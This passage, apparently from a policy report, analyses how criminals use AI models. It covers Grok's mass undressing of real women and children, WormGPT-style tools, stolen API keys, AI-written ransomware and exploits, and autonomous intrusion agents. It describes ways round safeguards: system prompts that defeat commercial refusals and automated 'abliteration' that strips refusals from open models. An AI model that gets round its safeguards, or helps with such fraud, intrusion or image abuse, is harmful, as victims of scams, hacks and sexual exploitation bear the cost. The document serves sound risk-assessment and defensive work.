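Control helps only if the provider uses it, and xAI chose to let its Grok Imagine service produce sexual content. In November 2025 Grok accounted for 12.7% of the results in the sexual Reddit forums, although its share in the general forums was higher. From late December, people used its image-editing feature on a huge scale to undress real women and children in photographs. One count put the peak at 7,751 sexualized images an hour. Another study, reported in the Guardian, estimated about 3 million in 11 days, or more than 11,000 an hour on average. That average is higher than the first count's peak, so the two must have counted different things.

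This abuse required no fine-tune, because the user supplied a photograph of the victim and xAI's service generated the images from it. After a public outcry, X, the social network where much of the abuse took place, limited some of the images. Nobody could have imposed a similar limit on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, can run on modified open-weight models but are about as easy to use as Grok. The research company Graphika counted 34 providers of synthetic intimate images, which together had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Their customers may not know what a base model is. Losing access to an app would stop many of them, at least until they found another, but the operator would still have the model.

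Committed offenders mostly avoid commercial services. On the forums that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) monitors, they warn each other that a company could keep their requests and identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use these services. In January 2026, analysts found a user who had posted 16 images and credited them to Grok. Three met the threshold for the least severe criminal category. The IWF could not verify the images' origin, and other dark-web forum users remained largely unwilling to risk using commercial services.

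## How quickly new models are put to criminal use

People imitating celebrities began using Flux in the month of its release, while offenders on dark-web forums still favored Stable Diffusion 1.5 two years after it came out. The delay varies just as much for criminal text tools. The developer of one program for sharing stolen access added a new model the day after that model was released. The seller of WolfGPT launched it on a model that OpenAI had already superseded.

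### Four dates

Accounts of how fast criminals adopt a model tend to mix up the dates of the model's release, the first version without safeguards, the first criminal use and the first public report.

Even the release date can mislead. EleutherAI published GPT-J in June 2021, but Lin and colleagues date its arrival on Hugging Face to March 2, 2022, the same day as 35 other uncensored models. Hugging Face only began recording creation dates that day, and it gives the same date to everything older. Counting from that date would make GPT-J's adoption look about nine months faster than it was. For a wrapper around a commercial model, the relevant date is when the API opened, which can be well after the maker launched its own app.

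A new model can be available without safeguards from the day it is released. When Mistral published Mixtral in December 2023, it offered a base model with no trained refusals alongside the version trained for chat. If a company publishes only the chat version, somebody has to remove the refusals before an uncensored version exists. A commercial model may never have an uncensored version, so sellers of criminal tools rely on a system prompt to get around its refusals.

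Outsiders almost never see the first criminal use of a model, so they usually date it by the first advertisement for a tool that runs on the model. That date can be too late, because offenders may have used the model privately for months beforehand. It can also be too early, because the seller may have launched the tool on another model and switched later. Investigators can miss the switch because they identify the model when they test the tool, which can be long after the advertisement appeared.

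The first public report comes later still, because investigators have to find the tool, get access to it, identify its base model and write up the results. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) appeared on June 18, 2025. The user xzin0vich had advertised the Mixtral version on October 26, 2024, 320 days after Mistral announced the model. Measured to the news story, the delay appears to be 555 days, but 42% of that time passed after the tool was advertised. For keanu's version, built on Grok, the story came 113 days after the advertisement.

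### Intervals in documented cases

The release dates in the table below come from the developers. The dates of use come from Lin and colleagues for the 2023 services, from TechRepublic for the two later WormGPTs, from Ukraine's CERT-UA for LameHug, and from Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) for stolen access.

| Base model | Tool | Model available | Earliest dated use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
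| GPT-J (reportedly) | WormGPT | June 2021 | July 2023 | 25 months |
| GPT-3.5 | XXXGPT | March 2023 (API) | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Llama 2 | FreedomGPT | July 2023 | October 2023 or earlier | About 3 months or less |
| Mixtral (probably) | xzin0vich's WormGPT | December 2023 | October 26, 2024 | 10½ months |
| Grok (probably) | keanu's WormGPT | November 2024 (API) | February 25, 2025 | Under 4 months |
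| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | LameHug | November 2024 | July 2025 or earlier | 8 months or less |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Proxy for stolen access | December 26, 2024 | A few days later | Days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Proxy for stolen access | January 20, 2025 | January 21, 2025 | 1 day |

An average of these intervals would mean very little, because the table has only eight cases and covers only tools that somebody found and matched to a model. It also leaves out models that criminals ignored.

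The 25-month delay before GPT-J was put to criminal use had more to do with the market than with the model. Hardly anyone was selling criminal chatbots before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. The first advertisement that Lin and colleagues found, for a service called CodeGPT, appeared 133 days later. The first payments they traced to WormGPT date from July 20, 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. WormGPT's creator could have started with GPT-J much earlier but would have had few customers.

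FreedomGPT better shows how fast an open-weight model can reach a service. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and by that October at the latest, FreedomGPT was offering an uncensored version, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, under the name Liberty. Lin and colleagues give no launch date for FreedomGPT, so it may have run on another model first.

### DeepSeek and the resellers

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, tracks reverse proxies, software that passes users' requests to model makers using a shared pool of keys. Much of this software is public, and anyone can copy and modify it. Days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, a proxy running on Hugging Face supported it. That version's developer added R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, the day after its release.

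The one-day figure is a minimum, because it measures how long it took to add the model to a menu, and use with a stolen key may have started later. But Sysdig also found a proxy that already held 55 DeepSeek keys. Sysdig published its findings on February 7, 2025, so people had collected those keys within six weeks of V3's release and 18 days of R1's. It wrote that users were "starting to take advantage" of the keys, though it gives no usage figures for DeepSeek.

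Both models were free to download, but with 671 billion parameters they are far too large to run on an ordinary computer. A stolen key gives a thief access without the hardware, and at no cost. It also makes adoption fast, because the developer only has to set where the software sends requests. A seller who wanted to run R1 privately would have needed servers, and probably a version with the refusals removed.

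The only crime in these cases may be stealing the access. Sysdig traced much of the demand to communities that use models for sexual content and role-play, which is often legal. The DeepSeek dates are therefore good evidence of how quickly resellers offered the models, but weak evidence of how soon anyone used them for fraud or malware.

### A prototype mistaken for ransomware

PromptLock, an AI-powered ransomware, would have been the fastest malware case on record if it had not turned out to be a university prototype. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the model it used, on August 5, 2025. ESET's researchers discovered the code 20 days later, on August 25, according to ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025). ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* also notes that the model had come out earlier that month.

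According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the New York University team had uploaded the code to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates ESET's discovery of the mistake to two days after ESET's announcement, but the correction on ESET's own article is dated September 3. Infosecurity Magazine also corrected its story. Anyone who had already added the case to a list of AI crimes would have had to remove it.

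iTnews writes that ESET took the files for functional ransomware made by criminals. ESET (2025) was more careful than that. Its article says that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET still calls it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible as a description of the technique.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains written instructions instead of finished attack code. A model turns the instructions into scripts on the victim's machine, which survey the computer, pick out sensitive files, steal or encrypt them and write a ransom note. According to iTnews, the models correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of system. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost roughly $0.70 at commercial prices.

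But Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already infected the computer. They left out breaking in, gaining higher privileges, evading security software, spreading to other machines, and negotiating and collecting the ransom. A criminal has to manage most of these to make money. iTnews also reports that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory.

The PromptLock prototype shows that by late August 2025, a freely downloadable model could write working scripts for several stages of a ransomware attack. The model refused some tasks, but the team used no jailbreak prompt and did not have to wait for an uncensored version. LameHug was a much simpler program, but unlike PromptLock it counts as an attack, because its operators emailed it to real government officials.

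### Growth in uncensored versions

The supply of models without safeguards has grown very quickly. In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues counted 42 uncensored models newly posted to Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. That is a 21-fold increase in 23 months. If growth had been steady, the doubling time would have been

23 × ln 2 / ln(872 / 42) ≈ 5.3 months.

Most of the models in that study were compressed copies of others, so this is mainly growth in postings.

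For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 originals appeared each month until the end of October 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

The jump coincided with the release of a free tool that automates abliteration, the removal of a model's refusals. Abliteration previously required some understanding of the model's internal workings. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU, says it can now take just a few minutes.

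In November 2025, the tool accounted for 132 original models, or 55.5% of that month's total. People used other methods to make the remaining 106 or so, slightly more than the earlier monthly average for all methods, so the tool seems to have added to the supply rather than replaced older techniques. One account used it on models from 72 families in 79 days, an average of one new family every 26 hours.

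At that pace, an uncensored version of a popular small model may now appear within days of the model's release. However, 10a Labs does not report how long after each base model's release the uncensored version appeared. Its counts also depend on a single pass by GPT-5, which sorted the models without any human check of its accuracy.

10a Labs counted 879 to 1,077 total uploads a month, including copies, in early 2026. Lin and colleagues counted 872 a year earlier, but they included base models that never had safeguards, while 10a Labs looked for models that somebody had altered. The small difference between the two counts is therefore not a reliable measure of growth.

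Counts of abliterated models alone are also hard to reconcile. NPR found more than 6,000 on Hugging Face in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. NCITE (2026), a US counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reported "more than 5,000" in September. The later figure is lower, perhaps because NCITE counted differently or used an older total. NCITE adds that no abliterated model existed in 2023, though hobbyists were already making uncensored models by training existing ones further.

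More uncensored models do not necessarily mean more criminal use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the growth began to speed up in mid-2025, months before the new tool appeared.

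10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. About 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, compared with 14% that mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The difficulty of installing uncensored models had apparently slowed developers more than a shortage of them had.

There is some direct evidence that offenders know about the abliteration tool. WYSU reports that the security company Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum asking how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommending the tool. It is not known whether anyone went on to make the calls.

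### The releases of 2026

The time from release to criminal use is known for few open-weight models released in 2026, mainly because researchers have not identified the models behind most of that year's criminal services. The closest case involves a legal business, Venice.ai, which openly sells uncensored models. It offers an uncensored version of GLM 4.7 Flash, a small Chinese model from early 2026. 10a Labs listed this version in September 2026, so it went on sale within about eight months of the original model's release, and possibly much sooner.

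The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on November 4, 2026. A month later, there seems to be no public account of a criminal service built on it. The lack of reports is almost no evidence that criminals are avoiding the model. Even a service advertised on the first day would first be reported between late February and late June 2027 if it took as long to come to light as the two later WormGPTs did.

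### Why old models stay in use

WolfGPT went on sale in July 2023 using Davinci-002, although OpenAI had been selling Davinci-003 since late 2022. Some more recent tools also run on old models. 10a Labs describes a developer with two hacking tools on GitHub, both using Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, an uncensored fine-tune from around the end of 2023. Dolphin models are used in 499 of the applications, or 30%, though that includes newer versions.

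Even people using stolen access do not always choose the newest model. Sysdig captured usage figures from a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. Its users consumed 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released in March 2024, accounted for 39% of the tokens, while OpenAI's newer o1 accounted for less than 0.2%. Price did not limit the users' choice of model, because the owners of the stolen keys were paying. Sysdig put the bill for Opus alone at nearly $39,000. Some of the stolen accounts may not have had access to o1, but many users probably preferred Opus for role-play.

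Hardware limits are a large part of the explanation for people who run models privately. When models are compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a small one fits on many home computers, but Mixtral, with about 47 billion parameters, needs 23 or 24 gigabytes of memory, about the limit of a high-end gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, needs 500 gigabytes. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

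Suppose Inkwell, the invented invoice-fraud tool, runs a small model on a machine rented for $300 a month, and its 300 subscribers pay a total of $24,000 a month. Moving to a large model on a server that rents for $10,800 a month would take another 44% of that revenue, and the fake invoices would probably fool about as many people as before.

Sellers use small models because of hardware limits, but those limits don't explain why the models are old. A small model from 2026 would run on the same machine as one from 2023, generally do better and cost nothing to download. Much of the reason must be habit. A developer can add Dolphin with one Ollama command, and people who copy an existing project also copy its choice of model. A seller who changes models also has to retest the system prompt and risks breaking something that customers already pay for.

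The old model may also be good enough, especially for scam emails. The sellers of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT kept using Davinci models until OpenAI retired them, which suggests they felt little pressure to upgrade.

Some of the apparent persistence comes from how researchers count. Projects usually stay on GitHub after their developers lose interest, and download totals keep growing as long as a model is available. A 2023 model in a 2026 count may belong to a tool that nobody has opened for two years. The two Dolphin-based hacking tools had 201 and 25 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Stars show that people noticed the tools, but not that anyone used them in an attack.

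## How much a stronger base model adds to different crimes

An offender still using a model from 2023 loses little when writing scam emails but a great deal when looking for unknown flaws in a web browser. The most direct way to measure the difference would be to give similar people models of different strength and compare what they can do. Most of the evidence is less direct. Benchmarks test a model on its own, and reports of real attacks rarely name the attacker's model, let alone show how the attack would have gone with a weaker one.

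### Phishing and scam text

A weak model already supplies most of what a mass phishing campaign needs in its text, including correct grammar, a plausible pretext and many small variations. Even the obsolete models that Lin and colleagues compared wrote mostly readable emails, so a stronger model can't improve readability much. But a readable email isn't necessarily persuasive, and newer models probably write more persuasive ones.

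Direct comparisons of how many people fall for emails from weak and strong models are scarce. There is still good reason to expect small returns, because the wording is only one stage of the fraud. Suppose a subscriber to Inkwell, the invented invoice-fraud tool, sends 10,000 fake invoices. Of these, 30% get past spam filters, 1% of the delivered ones persuade somebody to pay, and half of the payments reach an account that the subscriber can empty before a bank freezes it. The expected number of successful thefts is

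10,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 15.

A model that made the emails 20% more persuasive would raise this to 18. With the original model, a better supply of bank accounts that let 80% of the payments through would raise it to 24.

A stronger model probably matters more once a victim writes back. Some scams run for weeks, and a weak model's later replies may be inconsistent with its messages from the first day.

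### Simple malware

Small models can also write basic scripts and make simple decisions for malware. LameHug and PromptLock both used open-weight models that fit on a single high-end graphics card. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes an even less demanding case. PROMPTSPY, a program that gives an attacker control of an Android phone, sends a description of the screen's contents to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model, which returns the place to tap. This lets the program, for example, pin the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it keeps running.

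PROMPTSPY depends on a commercial provider, and Google disabled the assets behind it. The operators had prepared for such a disruption with a way to send infected phones a new API key without reinstalling anything. The task is also easy enough that a small open-weight model could probably do it.

The same report describes LONGSTREAM, malware from suspected Russian state-linked attackers. Its code checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Google thinks a model wrote these checks as padding to make the program look harmless. Almost any coding model could have written such padding.

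A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, handles larger programs and is better at debugging them. This is useful to someone building a whole set of tools, like the attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls. It is much less useful to the low-skilled offenders Hughes and colleagues studied, who can use ready-made scripts.

### Tailored fraud

A better model helps more with fraud aimed at a particular company, because that kind of fraud takes research. Google saw attackers ask models to map large companies' finance, security and human resources departments and their outside suppliers. The answers help an attacker decide whom to write to and whom to impersonate. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it.

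A weak model can write the email once somebody has collected these facts, while a strong one can also collect more of them itself and is less likely to invent a supplier. But much of the benefit comes from web access, which is part of the tooling and which Xanthorox, for example, lacked.

Google's examples show that attackers try these things, but not how much money anyone made or whether a cheaper model would have worked as well. Tailored fraud probably gains more from a stronger model than mass phishing does, but nobody can reliably quantify the difference.

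### Unknown software flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker does. To use one, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Models have improved quickly at both, but a model can be good at finding flaws and still poor at exploiting them.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. When they tested whether it could also exploit them, it wrote an exploit for one, but the exploit worked only in a test environment. Anthropic adds that Firefox's other layers of defence would have blunted the exploits Claude wrote.

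CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. Mozilla had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, so its monthly rate rose about 14-fold.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes this change both to better models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports. Mozilla also had engineers who know the code. A criminal gang with the same model would have found fewer usable flaws, at least at first.

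The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Tabbit relays Z.ai's own comparison of it with its predecessor and the best closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78% (Mythos 5) |
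| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 216 | 181 (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 293 | 247 (Fable 5) |

On CyberGym the free model matches the best closed ones, so a closed model seems to add almost nothing, though the test may have become too easy to show a difference. On the two exploit tests the closed models are well ahead, and extra time does not close the gap. GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Fable 5 did in two.

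Z.ai has an interest in making its model look good, which makes the wide gap on exploits more believable. It had expected the new training to improve only the model's ability to find flaws, and was surprised by how much its ability to exploit them improved too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) takes a more alarming view of the same release, noting that GLM-5.3 trailed only two of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench. Both descriptions are fair, because a model can rank third and still be far behind the top two.

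An open-weight model is much better at exploiting a flaw that somebody has already fixed, because the fix shows where to look. Software companies often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research group's studies, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. Inkwell's seller, who took in $24,000 a month, could afford that but probably couldn't afford the expertise to set it up.

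One criminal case involving a previously unknown flaw is well documented. In May 2026, Google reported that prominent cybercriminals had planned to attack many organizations at once with a zero-day exploit that Google believes they developed with AI. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the login check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers. Google worked with the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

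Google did not name the model but does not believe it was Gemini. Its evidence that a model was involved is mostly the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code.

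Google also argues that models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. Traditional scanners would miss this because they look for crashes and unsafe input, while a model can read the code and detect the contradiction. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong a model the criminals needed.

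Known use of zero-days has also risen. Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). AI may well be part of the reason, but August is a single month, and the count includes flaws that attackers found without AI.

### Intrusion run by AI agents

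An intrusion takes many steps, and an AI agent has to notice when one fails and try something else. A stronger model should therefore help more with intrusion than with any other crime discussed here. Google's reports from the autumn of 2026 show how quickly agents have taken over the work, but contain much less information about which models those agents used.

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker, apparently after money, first broke into an organization's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt, instructions for agents and written playbooks. The agents scanned for targets, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator (Riley, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

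Riley does not name the chatbot. The playbooks already laid out the scanning and harvesting, so the model did not have to devise the campaign. Ordinary scripts can also scan very fast. The model's clearest contribution was troubleshooting, which would otherwise have required a person to stay at the keyboard.

At that point Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target, but in November it reported one. Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a system it calls exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system watched for security patches to popular web software, compared the code before and after each patch to infer the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. The system's own code had comments in Russian, and most of the identifiable targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

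Otto reports that exploit_agent used both frontier and locally hosted models, but doesn't name them. The operator may have used the local models to save money, or for requests that the commercial models refused. A useful test would be to run the system on the local models alone and count how many of its exploits still worked.

The success rate is also unclear, because some of the victims' data on the server could have come from password-guessing scripts stored on the same machine. The system left a lot of evidence behind, so it would suit an attacker who cares more about speed than staying hidden.

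Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports Google's view that attackers may gain more from using models to exploit patched flaws than to find zero-days, because a patch limits the amount of code to examine. Many organizations take weeks to install a patch, which leaves plenty of targets. If Google is right, the best models may add less to real attacks than tests on unknown flaws suggest.

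The speed of attacks is already a serious problem. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Security researchers had used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organizations. From one foothold, the attackers took control of the victim's whole network within minutes.

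On October 21, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Almost any model can produce something that looks like an exploit, but producing one that works still takes a strong model, a skilled person or both.

The best-documented attack using a named open-weight model family had mixed results. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes Unit 42's investigation of one Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker connected Hermes Agent, a free program for running AI agents, to a DeepSeek model and controlled the agent through Telegram. When the first attempts failed, the agent searched for other serious flaws by itself, surveyed ten product families and ranked the options.

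Its three recorded attempts to exploit those flaws all failed, because the targets required a login or had disabled the vulnerable setting. The attacker did better by hand, stealing data through one flaw and running commands through another. No intended target was fully compromised. A stronger model might have chosen its targets better, but it could not have exploited a setting that the owner had disabled. Poireault does not say which version of DeepSeek was used, so the case is hard to compare with benchmark results.

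Some attackers seem willing to accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group linked to China that Google suspects of running an open-weight model inside victims' cloud systems. No AI company could monitor the requests, and the victims paid for the computing. This was espionage, but a criminal gang that can break into a cloud account could do the same.

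### Skill, infrastructure and cashing out

For most crimes, offenders are probably held back by something other than the model. The criminals with the zero-day exploit still needed their victims' valid usernames and passwords, because the flaw only let them skip the second login check. Ransomware scripts like PromptLock's are no use to a criminal who cannot break in or collect the ransom. The FortiGate attacker used commercial models but still failed against better-defended targets.

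Criminals often need other people to turn what they steal into money. TeamPCP, a criminal group that has compromised widely used free software to steal credentials, makes money by selling what it steals or working with ransomware and extortion gangs, according to The Hacker News. A stronger model might help TeamPCP steal more credentials, but it would not create more buyers.

Physical infrastructure matters too. In November, Google described a contractor who was building a platform for influence operations with help from Gemini. The platform was meant to run more than 100,000 social media accounts, which required farms of cloud phones.

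John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told The Hacker News that it is now safe to assume all attackers use AI and have benefited from it. That assumption may be right, but it does not measure how much they gained. Stronger models are reducing the need for technical skill faster than they are easing the other usual limits on crime. An agent that fixes its own errors replaces some of an experienced intruder's knowledge. The need for bank accounts, buyers and accomplices has changed much less, so faster intrusion could leave gangs with more stolen access than they can turn into money.

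### How far open-weight models are behind

If strong models add most to exploits and intrusion, it matters how soon the same ability becomes free to download. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to seven:

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
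| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated intrusions | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

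*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on one index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights became public. By December 3, another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, which made the lag 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day every day between releases, two correct estimates made on different dates can differ by a month.

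A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability, because a few months can make a large difference when closed models improve suddenly. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, 31 points above Kimi. Epoch AI puts the average gap in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Some of the cyber estimates come from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tests. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

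The lag is longer for long intrusions than for general ability, and a likely reason is that small errors add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 90% a step, the figure is about 12%. Two models that look similar on short questions can therefore differ threefold on a long task. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the true difference is usually smaller.

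Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or by accident. A criminal's target is more like a private test, because models haven't been trained on it.

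Hardware adds to the delay for offenders who cannot run the largest models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within about a year. A small-time seller with one gaming computer is therefore further behind than in the headline figures. This extra delay does not apply to a gang that steals cloud computing.

Refusals can shorten the lag between closed and open-weight models for offenders. A closed model is no use for a task it refuses, so the relevant comparison is between an open-weight model and the best closed model that will do the task. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models' safeguards are easy to get around and that the models cost much less to run. For someone whose requests the closed models keep refusing, an open-weight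 model may already be the strongest one available, which would make the lag zero.

The lag between closed and free models hardly matters for scam emails, but it matters a great deal for software flaws. During the lag, defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws that a free model will soon be able to exploit, as Mozilla did with 423 fixes in April. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time for this. A fix also protects only the people who have installed it.

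## The argument that criminals will switch to another model

People who favor releasing a model despite the risk of crime often argue from substitution, which means that offenders switch to another model or method when one is closed off. Those who make the strongest version of the argument accept that AI helps criminals and that a company could keep its own model away from them, but deny that this would prevent much crime. Kriminal is already connected to models other than Grok, and Inkwell, the invented invoice-fraud tool, could write its emails with any of a dozen small models.

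Withholding a model also keeps it from honest users. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the benefits of open-weight models for these users, including research that closed models' filters would block and the option of keeping medical or financial data on their own machines. A company that withholds a model much like those already available denies users these benefits and adds very little safety.

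### Marginal uplift

Whether the argument works depends on how much worse the offender's next-best option is and how much trouble it is to switch. For a given offender and task, let *V*ₘ be the value of using model *m*, *V*ₐ the value of an alternative *a*, and *S*ₐ the cost of switching to it in money, time and risk. The marginal uplift of *m* is

*U*ₘ = *V*ₘ − maxₐ (*V*ₐ − *S*ₐ)

The "max" is the value of the best remaining option, which may be to use no model at all. Suppose Inkwell's seller makes $20,000 a month with the current model and would make $19,500 a month with a rival model, before a one-time expense of $300 for testing. The alternative is worth $19,200 in the first month, so the current model's marginal uplift is $800 that month and $500 a month afterward. If the business could not exist without AI, the current model's total uplift is still $20,000 a month.

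Switching costs discourage offenders who already have a working tool from moving to a new model. Withholding an unreleased model therefore takes less from them than withdrawing one they have built their tools around. Unfortunately, a developer of open-weight models can only withhold a model, because it cannot withdraw one after release.

The formula is also flawed because it lets the offender choose only one model. Two models may do more harm together than either could alone, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The FortiGate attacker, for example, used different providers for different jobs. In such cases, the right comparison is between what the offender can do with all the models and what they can do with all of them except *m*. A mediocre model could have high marginal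 uplift if it does the one step that all the better models refuse.

### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model usually buys time, because an equal arrives eventually. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the stronger model, *p*₂ the rate with the best substitute, *n* the number of attempts a month and *t* the number of months until an equal arrives, then

successes avoided = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *n* × *t*

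In an invented example, offenders succeed 60% of the time with the stronger model and 45% of the time with the weaker one. They make 1,000 attempts a month, and another model as good as the stronger one becomes available after six months.

| Case | Calculation | Successes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.15 × 1,000 × 6 | 900 |
| One-month lag | 0.15 × 1,000 × 1 | 150 |
| Only a tenth of offenders can use the stronger model | 0.15 × 100 × 6 | 90 |
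| Stronger model also doubles the number of attempts | (0.60 × 2,000 − 0.45 × 1,000) × 6 | 4,500 |

The third case assumes that each offender makes the same number of attempts. Nine in ten offenders lack the hardware or skill for the stronger model, so they use the weaker one whatever its maker decides. The last case may be the most realistic for intrusion, where AI has let attackers try many more targets. If so, a calculation based on success rates alone would miss most of the harm.

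Estimates from 2026 put the open-weight lag at about two to seven months, so both lags in the table are close to that range. But the delay ends when offenders can get any adequate substitute. That could be a rival commercial model with weak refusals, which might be available well before an open-weight one.

The 900 is also a one-off gain from withholding a single model. If every leading developer held back each new generation for six months, and the gap between generations stayed the same, offenders would remain 15 points behind and the gain would continue at 150 a month. No single company can achieve this, because withholding its model stops helping as soon as a competitor releases a similar one.

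### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the decision to publish a model's parameters. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open-weight models compared with closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open-weight models.
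3. Establish which defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not, on their own, demonstrated an added risk, though there may have been one. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but the test does not always favour openness.

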